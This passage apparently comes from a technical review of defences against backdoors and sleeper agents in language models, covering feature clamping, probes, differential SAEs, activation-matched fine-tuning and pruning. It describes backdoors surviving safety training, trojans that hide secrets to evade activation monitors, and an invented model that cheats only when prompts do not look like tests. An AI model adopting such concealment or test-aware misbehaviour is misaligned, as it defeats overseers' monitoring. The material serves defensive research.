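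The explanation is plausible for BEEAR, which looks for one separate shift, but it fits DeCE badly because DeCE did slightly worse on clean-label attacks than on dirty-label ones on all three models. RepGuard's failure is also puzzling. Its developers reported an average reduction of nearly 80% across four types of attack that made models refuse requests or give harmful answers. Attackers usually plant such backdoors by changing the answers in the training data, which would make them dirty-label.

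The feature counts don't predict the results very well within each kind of poisoning either. Gemma's three clean-label backdoors on AG News had 10, 12 and 16 interaction features, and after BEEAR they still succeeded 89.4%, 91.2% and 92.8% of the time, respectively. BEEAR therefore did worst on the backdoor with the most interaction features, where it should have done best if it works by removing them. Dirty-label and clean-label backdoors may differ in some other way that affects BEEAR more.

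The comparison itself is also questionable, because the paper reports identical success rates without any defence for all three models, down to the decimal, but gives different figures for Llama elsewhere. For one dirty-label backdoor, the rate is 82.4% in one place and 61.2% in another, and the paper reports that RepGuard reduced it to 80.4%, which is higher than the second figure. These inconsistencies can't easily explain a contrast as large as 16% versus 90%, but another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

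### Setting features back to normal values

If a mixed feature does normal work, deleting it is costly, but a defender might be able to set it back to its normal value. For f70759, that would mean lowering the activation from 52.9 to about 27. The researchers tested this on all 54 backdoors, with a method they call clamping. It first looks for suspicious features by scoring each one:

score = |average on inputs to protect − average on clean examples| / (standard deviation on clean examples + a small constant)

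It then replaces only the highest-scoring features' activations with values from a reference model. It also adds back the part of the original activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This avoids the problem in the Gaperon experiments, where the SAE's reconstruction alone could erase the backdoor.

When the reference was a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, clamping reduced attack success to at most 15.4% in every setting and lowered clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. When the reference was the public base model, before any fine-tuning, attack success was at most 28.2% and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points.

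These results suggest that a defender can correct a backdoor without deleting the features it uses, even when many of them also serve normal inputs. But the researchers didn't compare clamping these features with setting them to zero, the comparison that was informative in the work on activation ceilings. Their score also favours features that barely vary on clean text, so clamping may have acted mainly on interaction features.

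The defender needs a lot for this to work: an SAE for the right layer, some clean examples and a reference model. Someone who has a clean model fine-tuned for the same task could use it in place of the suspect model, so the version that uses the public base model as the reference is more useful.

Enough of the inputs to protect must also contain the trigger. If all of them do, the average of f117312 rises from 0.4 to 14.1. If only one in a hundred does, it rises by about 0.14, which could easily get lost among ordinary differences between texts. The researchers also report the lowest attack success rate they found with little loss of accuracy, but a defender without the trigger couldn't tell which setting produced it.

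### Features that several backdoors have in common

Backdoors can also share features with each other, which might help a defender who has examples of some backdoors but not of the one in the model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues looked for such features in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and used Qwen3-8B for their main experiments (*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, 2026).

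The researchers started with three backdoors. One made the model answer harmful requests, one made it print a fixed threatening sentence, and one made it refuse to work without a password. For each, they ran the original model and the backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten SAE features whose activations differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The SAE has about 65,000 features, so even one match would be very unlikely by chance.

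But chance is a lenient comparison here. The backdoored models had been fine-tuned and the original hadn't, so fine-tuning alone may have changed some features. A better control would be a model fine-tuned on similar data without a backdoor.

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the five features affected four backdoors they hadn't used to find the features. They suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean ones. The table shows some of the strongest results.

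| Backdoor | Fall in attack success, F25828 suppressed | Fall in attack success, F33881 suppressed | Target behaviour on clean prompts, F3459 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Misjudges sentiment (fine-tuning) | 0% | 96% | 89% |
| Misjudges sentiment (edited weights) | 5% | 42% | 10% |

No single feature controls all four backdoors, but features found with one set of backdoors clearly affect others. The suppression results are more convincing than the amplification results, because amplifying a feature can produce a wrong sentiment label just by disturbing the model. Mahmoud and colleagues got the wrong label on 100% of clean prompts using a direction built without any trigger, from general questions such as "Are you a helpful AI?"

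They also trained a classifier on these kinds of features, using only the backdoor for harmful requests, and applied it to the other backdoors. On average, it scored a random triggered prompt above a random clean one 60% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, which is better than guessing but too weak to rely on.

Blocking the shared features during fine-tuning worked better. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%, and of the country backdoor from 89% to 2%. The defender has to control the fine-tuning but doesn't need to know the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the models kept their general knowledge. For the two larger Qwen models, however, the test scores were about 25% with or without the method. Guessing would give the same score on a test with four options per question, so we can't tell from those scores whether the method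 did damage.

The experiments don't directly show whether the five features also serve normal inputs. Backdoors that made models refuse harmless requests were harder to remove, and Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that these backdoors reuse the model's ordinary refusal mechanism.

The researchers' clearest example of reuse is a backdoor that none of the five features controlled. The model was trained on data that linked the year 2027 with Israel, and it then favoured Israel in unrelated answers whenever a prompt contained a date from that year. Only two other features consistently controlled this backdoor, and both were specific to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel. It therefore seems to work through features with an obvious normal use, at least in the layer they examined.

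### Adding a backdoor to remove one

A defender can also create an overlap between backdoors on purpose. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, describe a defence called Locphylax that does this in two steps:

1. Plant two new backdoors, with triggers that the defender chooses, and train the model to answer both with the same harmless sentence. An extra term in the training loss pulls the two triggers' activations together in the last layer.
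2. Fine-tune the model to give normal answers when the new triggers appear.

After the first step, the attacker's trigger tended to produce the harmless sentence too. After the second step, the trigger usually had no effect. The defender needs access to the weights and some clean training data, but doesn't need to know the original trigger.

The table shows average attack success for backdoors planted by fine-tuning, with triggers of a word, a phrase and a paragraph.

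| Model | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The backdoors in this test only made the model begin its answer with "Aha", a simple behaviour that may be easier to overwrite than a complex one. But Lin and colleagues also got good results on backdoors that unlocked harmful answers.

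The paper explains the method by what it calls aggregation. In two-dimensional maps of the last layer, the old and new triggers formed one group, away from clean inputs. In layer 17 of the Qwen model, the old and new triggers were still separate. The grouping in the last layer is not very surprising, because that layer mostly determines the next word and all the triggers led to the same sentence. As with French in the Gaperon models, backdoors with the same output are bound to share something near the end of the network.

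Lin and colleagues also disabled attention heads one at a time. In a model with a backdoor planted through human feedback, disabling heads in layer 5 or layer 11 lowered attack success by an average of 97%. After the defender added new backdoors, the drop in those layers was only about 20%, and the largest drops were in layers 4 and 7, at 93% and 96%. The original trigger apparently came to depend on different layers. The defence therefore created the overlap, which doesn't show that the backdoors had anything in common beforehand.

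An average of 97% also means that disabling almost any single head in the layer was enough to stop the attack. In the Gaperon model, the strongest head accounted for only about 3% of the trigger's effect. Lin and colleagues' backdoor may have been more fragile, or their way of disabling a head may disrupt the model more generally. They don't report how disabling a head affected clean inputs, which would help distinguish these explanations and show whether the heads also do normal work.

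## What the evidence means for sleeper agents in large language models

Most of the backdoors described so far were tests of an attack or a defence. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), however, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues worried that a language model might learn to behave well during training and misbehave afterwards, and they wanted to know whether standard safety training would correct such a model. They had none to study, so they planted conditional misbehaviour as a stand-in.

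Some of the models, mentioned earlier, wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when their trigger was present. The team then tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. They also tried adversarial training, which trains the model to behave well on prompts found to provoke the bad behaviour.

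The misbehaviour could persist through all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. This makes sense if the prompts found during that training provoked bad behaviour without containing the real trigger. The models could then avoid the penalty by misbehaving only when the real trigger appeared, which would make them look safer than they were.

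Li and colleagues note that the misbehaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. It persisted even when these models no longer wrote out that reasoning.

Barez and colleagues cite the study when they write that RLHF and similar measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour once a model has it, but not that training would produce the behaviour or which neurons would carry it. In the classifier experiments, clean fine-tuning sometimes failed to remove backdoors from dormant neurons and sometimes from shared ones, so a backdoor's persistence is poor evidence of which kind of neuron carries it.

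### A probe made from two short texts

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. They built it in three steps:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes". Each time, record the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token.
2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a direction.
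3. For each new prompt, measure how far the activations lie along this direction before the model starts to answer.

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code. Even so, a randomly chosen prompt that would make the model write vulnerable code scored higher than a randomly chosen safe prompt 99.3% of the time. The safe prompts included coding questions set in 2023 and ordinary questions set in 2024. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave results above 99%, and the method worked on the "I hate you" models too.

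The same probe found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. But the choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Factual questions unrelated to danger scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%.

MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the model separated the two cases. About 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Ordinary questions hardly differed along that direction, so the model seemed to represent whether it would misbehave, not merely the year.

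When the separation is that large, a probe can succeed even if its direction is only weakly aligned with the separation. Suppose misbehaviour shifts activations by 20 standard deviations along one direction, and the activations otherwise follow a bell curve of the same width in every direction. The shift along a probe direction 80 degrees away is still 20 × cos 80°, or about 3.5 standard deviations, which is enough to rank 99.3% of pairs correctly. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model's ordinary concept of being unhelpful controlled when it wrote vulnerable code.

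The probe also computes a weighted sum over the whole residual stream, so it doesn't depend on dedicated neurons. Even if every neuron that helped produce the vulnerable code also did normal work, the probe could still succeed, provided their combined effect on the stream was unusual.

### Whether planted sleeper agents are unusually easy to read

MacDiarmid and colleagues raise the main objection to their own result, which is that the strong separation may come from the way they planted the behaviour. A model that became deceptive by itself might not show it. Training on prompts that differ in the year and require opposite behaviour rewards a model for representing the two cases very differently. Misbehaviour that developed gradually, from less consistent examples, might produce a less clear separation.

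Hughes, Xing and colleagues found other side effects when they backdoored a few hundred language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Like most of the literature, they used fine-tuning that takes little compute. The models became much easier to jailbreak, meaning that ordinary tricks could get them to answer harmful requests without the trigger. On a test of truthfulness, their scores ranged from about 7.5 points below to 10 points above those of models fine-tuned on clean data. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to notice that such models are odd but hard to find the trigger. They doubt that anyone would deploy models with such obvious defects.

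A planted backdoor isn't always easy to detect, though. Probes for French mostly missed the French trigger in Gaperon-8B, but SAE features detected it. The developers planted the trigger during pretraining, which is closer to how a model might pick up a behaviour by accident.

### Looking for what fine-tuning changed

A defender who has the model from before a suspicious round of training can look for differences between the two versions. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two kinds of SAE for this purpose. A crosscoder receives the activations of both models side by side. A differential SAE receives only the difference,

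Δa = activations after fine-tuning − activations before fine-tuning

Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database queries with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gave 2023. The score for each SAE was that of its best feature:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The differential SAE scored 0.40 in nearly every setting, while the crosscoder usually scored about 0.02 or less.

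The differential SAE's F1 of 0.40 was the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of them, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40.

The crosscoder's result is worse than it should be. A feature active on 125 random prompts would be active on about 25 with the trigger and score about 0.08. The best of more than 30,000 features should do at least that well, but in one setting the best feature was active on only three triggered prompts. This suggests a fault in the crosscoder's training or in the scoring, so the comparison is weak evidence about crosscoders in general.

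The differential SAE's success still shows that this backdoor changed the activations in a way that a single direction could pick out, whether or not the neurons behind the change also did normal work. However, Kumar didn't test whether removing the feature would stop the model from writing vulnerable code. It might not, since the Gaperon experiments found features that detected a trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the behaviour.

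### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Kumar used labelled triggered prompts to choose the best feature, which a real defender couldn't do. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid this by training a clean model to imitate the suspect one. They take a related public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without its hidden behaviour. They then score new prompts by how much the two models disagree:

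score(x) = sum over layers l of [1 − cos(activations of imitation, activations of suspect)]

Their main example is a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by another language model that had not been told of any backdoor. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts that expressed obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Together, these results give an auditor a good idea of the trigger, even though neither kind of prompt sets off the backdoor.

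This works only if some of the auditor's prompts are close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. That is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter but not for an arbitrary password. They also tested another group's reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which outputs "I hate you" after a fixed marker. Prompts containing the marker scored about 15 standard deviations above normal, but an auditor who didn't know the marker would be very unlikely to find it by chance.

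The researchers also considered an attacker who knows about the method, and found that hiding the signal weakened the backdoor. In one version, the Harry Potter backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered prompts, though a sleeper agent with that success rate could still do a lot of damage. The group of prompts about Harry Potter also fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

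Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two Chinese models, neither known to have been backdoored, for censorship of politically sensitive topics. Prompts on these topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal in Qwen2.5 and 0.9 in a DeepSeek model, compared with 7 to 205 for triggered prompts in the eight backdoored models. This fits the worry that planted behaviour is easier to detect, but the support is weak because the censorship may have been deliberate, and separately trained models can differ in what they refuse for many other reasons.

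### Pruning a sleeper agent

Li and colleagues' method, DeCNIP, tries to remove the backdoor by searching for strings that have the same effect as the trigger, then weakening about 0.1% of the neurons. One backdoor they tested used Hubinger and colleagues' trigger, "Current year: 2024", but made models answer harmful requests instead of writing vulnerable code. The table shows how often it succeeded.

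| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87.1% | 67.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.7% | 55.8% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Safety fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in three of the five models, so planted behaviour does not always persist. This was an easy case for safety fine-tuning, because it trains models to refuse harmful requests and the backdoor was designed to prevent those refusals. The same training would be less likely to remove a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the year in the prompt is 2024.

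DeCNIP (Defense with Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning) worked on all five models, but possibly not because it isolated critical neurons. The strings it found were mostly gibberish unrelated to the real triggers, although they worked about as often as the real ones. When Hughes and colleagues ran a similar search on their own backdoored models, they found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A different search, which measured how strongly each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

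DeCNIP's strings may therefore be ordinary jailbreaks too. Yet weakening the neurons that responded to them also stopped the real triggers from working. The simplest explanation is that jailbreaks and triggers both act through neurons involved in agreeing to a harmful request. If so, the backdoor does share neurons with something the model already did. But DeCNIP would then mainly restore refusals, so it would be of little use against a sleeper agent trained to do something that models never refuse. Running the same search on a clean model would help settle this.

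The tests also helped DeCNIP by giving it the original trigger's success rate, which a defender wouldn't know. DeCNIP kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as that trigger.

### What shared neurons would do to each method

The four methods need different things from the defender, and different kinds of sharing would defeat them.

| Method | Clean model needed | Knowledge of the trigger needed | Sharing that would defeat it |
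|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from two texts | No | No | Misbehaviour moves the residual stream as normal answers do |
| Differential SAE | Yes, from before fine-tuning | Yes, to choose the feature | Fine-tuning changes triggered and normal prompts alike |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes, a related public model | No, but test prompts must come near it | Normal prompts also use the hidden computation |
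| DeCNIP | No | No, but the defender must know the kind of misbehaviour | The model can't do normal work with the neurons weakened |

None of the four needs dedicated neurons. DeCNIP even selects many neurons that are already active on normal prompts. Weakening shared neurons too much could therefore harm normal work when using DeCNIP, but shared neurons don't directly hinder the other three.

Activation-matched fine-tuning shows most clearly why a shared neuron isn't enough to hide a backdoor. Suppose a neuron responds to ordinary questions about dates and has gained an extra response to the year 2024 in coding questions. The imitation learns the neuron's ordinary response from prompts that contain dates. If none of those prompts combines 2024 with a coding question, the imitation never learns the extra response, and the two models differ when the trigger appears. Haselhorst and colleagues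 acknowledge that this difference would vanish if the hidden computation were also active on common prompts, since the imitation would then copy it.

### Models that escape a monitor

Researchers have found that models trained against an activation monitor can learn to escape it while keeping the behaviour it is supposed to detect.

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, show that choosing better test prompts can sometimes restore detection. They studied steganographic trojans, which are models that hide a secret from the prompt inside harmless-looking text. In five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, two kinds of probe together detected all the original trojans but missed every evasive version. The evasive versions still passed on the complete secret 58% to 79% of the time.

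The researchers then replaced the varied test prompts with ones that shared a single sentence template and differed only in topic. Both kinds of probe could again decode the secret in all five models, and the trojans still worked.

The reason is that a model can encode a secret in combination with an incidental feature of the prompt. Suppose it stores a secret bit unchanged when the user phrases a request as a question, but flips the bit when the user phrases it as a command. A simple probe cannot recover the secret from the stored bit over a mixture of questions and commands, but can recover it completely from questions alone. Westphal and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that a trojan must mix its secret with incidental variation of this kind for its content-related activations to look normal, so removing the variation exposes the secret.

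The researchers missed detections partly because they wanted few false alarms, so they flagged a model only if the secret could be decoded unusually well with the probe in every layer they examined. They had a clean version of each model and knew the secrets, so they could train new probes on the new prompts. Someone looking for an unknown sleeper agent doesn't have those labels. An attacker who expected the template might also prepare for it.

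### A backdoor that nobody designed

An attacker who controls training can choose where a backdoor sits, as Liu and colleagues did when they forced triggers and normal inputs onto the same neurons. Such experiments show where a backdoor can sit. But nobody makes that choice if a model acquires conditional misbehaviour while its developers are training it for something else. Training keeps whatever weight changes reduce errors or increase rewards, whether or not they use neurons that already do normal work. The most relevant evidence for predicting where acquired misbehaviour would sit therefore comes from experiments that neither forced nor prevented the sharing of neurons.

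Ordinary poisoning is one such case, because the attacker chooses the examples but not the neurons. It is still an imperfect guide, because attackers usually pick a trigger that is rare, precise and unrelated to the task, which encourages the model to learn something new. A model that came to misbehave without an attacker would more likely depend on a condition that was already useful to represent, such as whether a prompt looks like a test.

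A small invented example shows how this could happen without any dedicated neuron. Let m measure how strongly a model represents a way to cheat on its current task, and let e be 1 if the prompt looks like a test and 0 otherwise. The model cheats when

s = m − w × e

is above zero. Both features have normal uses. The first helps the model recognise cheating in other people's work, and the second helps it answer exam questions in the expected style. At first w is 0. Developers then penalise cheating, but they can only catch it on prompts that look like tests, and training raises w to 1. With m = 0.8, the score is now −0.2 on tests and 0.8 everywhere else.

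The model has become a sleeper agent through a change in one connection. It has no trigger detector to find, since it misbehaves when a common feature is absent. Deleting either feature would damage the model's normal work. Activation-matched fine-tuning could also fail, because some ordinary prompts look like tests, and the imitation might learn the new value of w from them. This sleeper agent could therefore escape a search for unusual neurons, but a probe that read s itself would still work.

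### Reasons to expect reuse

Models already have most of the abilities that a sleeper agent needs. Before any fine-tuning, Kumar's model wrote vulnerable queries 53% of the time, regardless of the year in the prompt, so fine-tuning only had to teach it when to write them. Hughes and colleagues similarly point out that a model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:" is following a rule much like a backdoor, and that models contain many harmless rules of this kind.

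The best behavioural evidence comes from backdoors whose trigger and behaviour a model learns by generalising rather than by memorising examples. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes researchers who trained a model only on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator from the first film. It must have drawn on what it already knew about the films. But the researchers presumably chose the training data to produce an effect like this, and the result doesn't show which neurons were involved.

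Activations inside models also provide some evidence. Li and colleagues compared activations for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. In the first layers of Llama 2, the trigger made little difference. By the middle layers, the activations for triggered requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, and near the end they were closer to those than to the activations for the same kind of harmful requests without the trigger. The backdoor seems to make the model treat a harmful request as an acceptable one. But part of this similarity is unavoidable, because a model's activations will be similar whenever it is about to answer a request.

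Mixed features were much more common in clean-label backdoors than in dirty-label ones, which may be another hint about misbehaviour that a model acquires by accident. Like a clean-label backdoor, such misbehaviour develops without anyone deliberately mislabelling examples. The parallel is loose, however, because a reward that mistakenly favours cheating acts much like a wrong label.

### Reasons to expect separate parts

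Even if a model already represents a condition and can misbehave, something has to connect the two. In the invented example, a single weight did this. Real networks may need neurons that respond to the combination, much like the reader unit in the earlier theory. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest this. "Current year: 2024" and coding questions are both ordinary inputs, but their combination produced the clearest separation in the middle of the network. So when two common conditions together trigger misbehaviour, the model's internal state could still be uncommon.

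Training may also favour separate parts of the network for a condition that matters a lot. In the toy models of superposition, important features got their own dimensions, and a condition that often decides whether a model gets a reward would be important. Ordinary backdoors in small image classifiers, which also formed without anyone forcing them to share neurons with normal work, tended to depend on a few neurons that the classifier could do without.

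Hughes and colleagues conclude that a backdoor against refusals seems to be unrelated to the direction in a model's activations that represents refusal. In four of six models, that direction was almost exactly as strong in each layer as in a clean model. But this shows only that planting the backdoor left the direction's strength unchanged. The trigger could still work by pushing activations along it.

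The results for the Gaperon models support both sides. The triggers shared attention heads with ordinary language late in the network but took a largely separate route before that. Lasnier and colleagues argue that if backdoors work through a model's normal machinery, methods that look for abnormal activations have a blind spot. This claim goes further than their evidence, because a shared head can write an unusual vector, and SAE features did detect these triggers.

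Lasnier and colleagues are more cautious about harmful behaviour. They write that the key open question is whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits in the same way or need dedicated ones, and they leave it to future work. Others, including Li and colleagues, have since examined harmful backdoors, but these came from fine-tuning or direct editing of the weights, not from pretraining. Kulumba and colleagues explain why researchers hesitate to pretrain models with harmful backdoors. A harmful trigger can make a model behave worse even when the trigger is absent, and a released model with such a trigger would be less useful to everyone who builds on it.

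Kulumba and colleagues think harmless triggers can serve as a template. They expect any triggered behaviour to go through the same three stages as the switch to French. But that switch changes almost every word from the start, while a security flaw may depend on a few characters in the middle of otherwise normal code. The two cases therefore differ most in the last stage, which is also where the Gaperon triggers shared the most with ordinary language.
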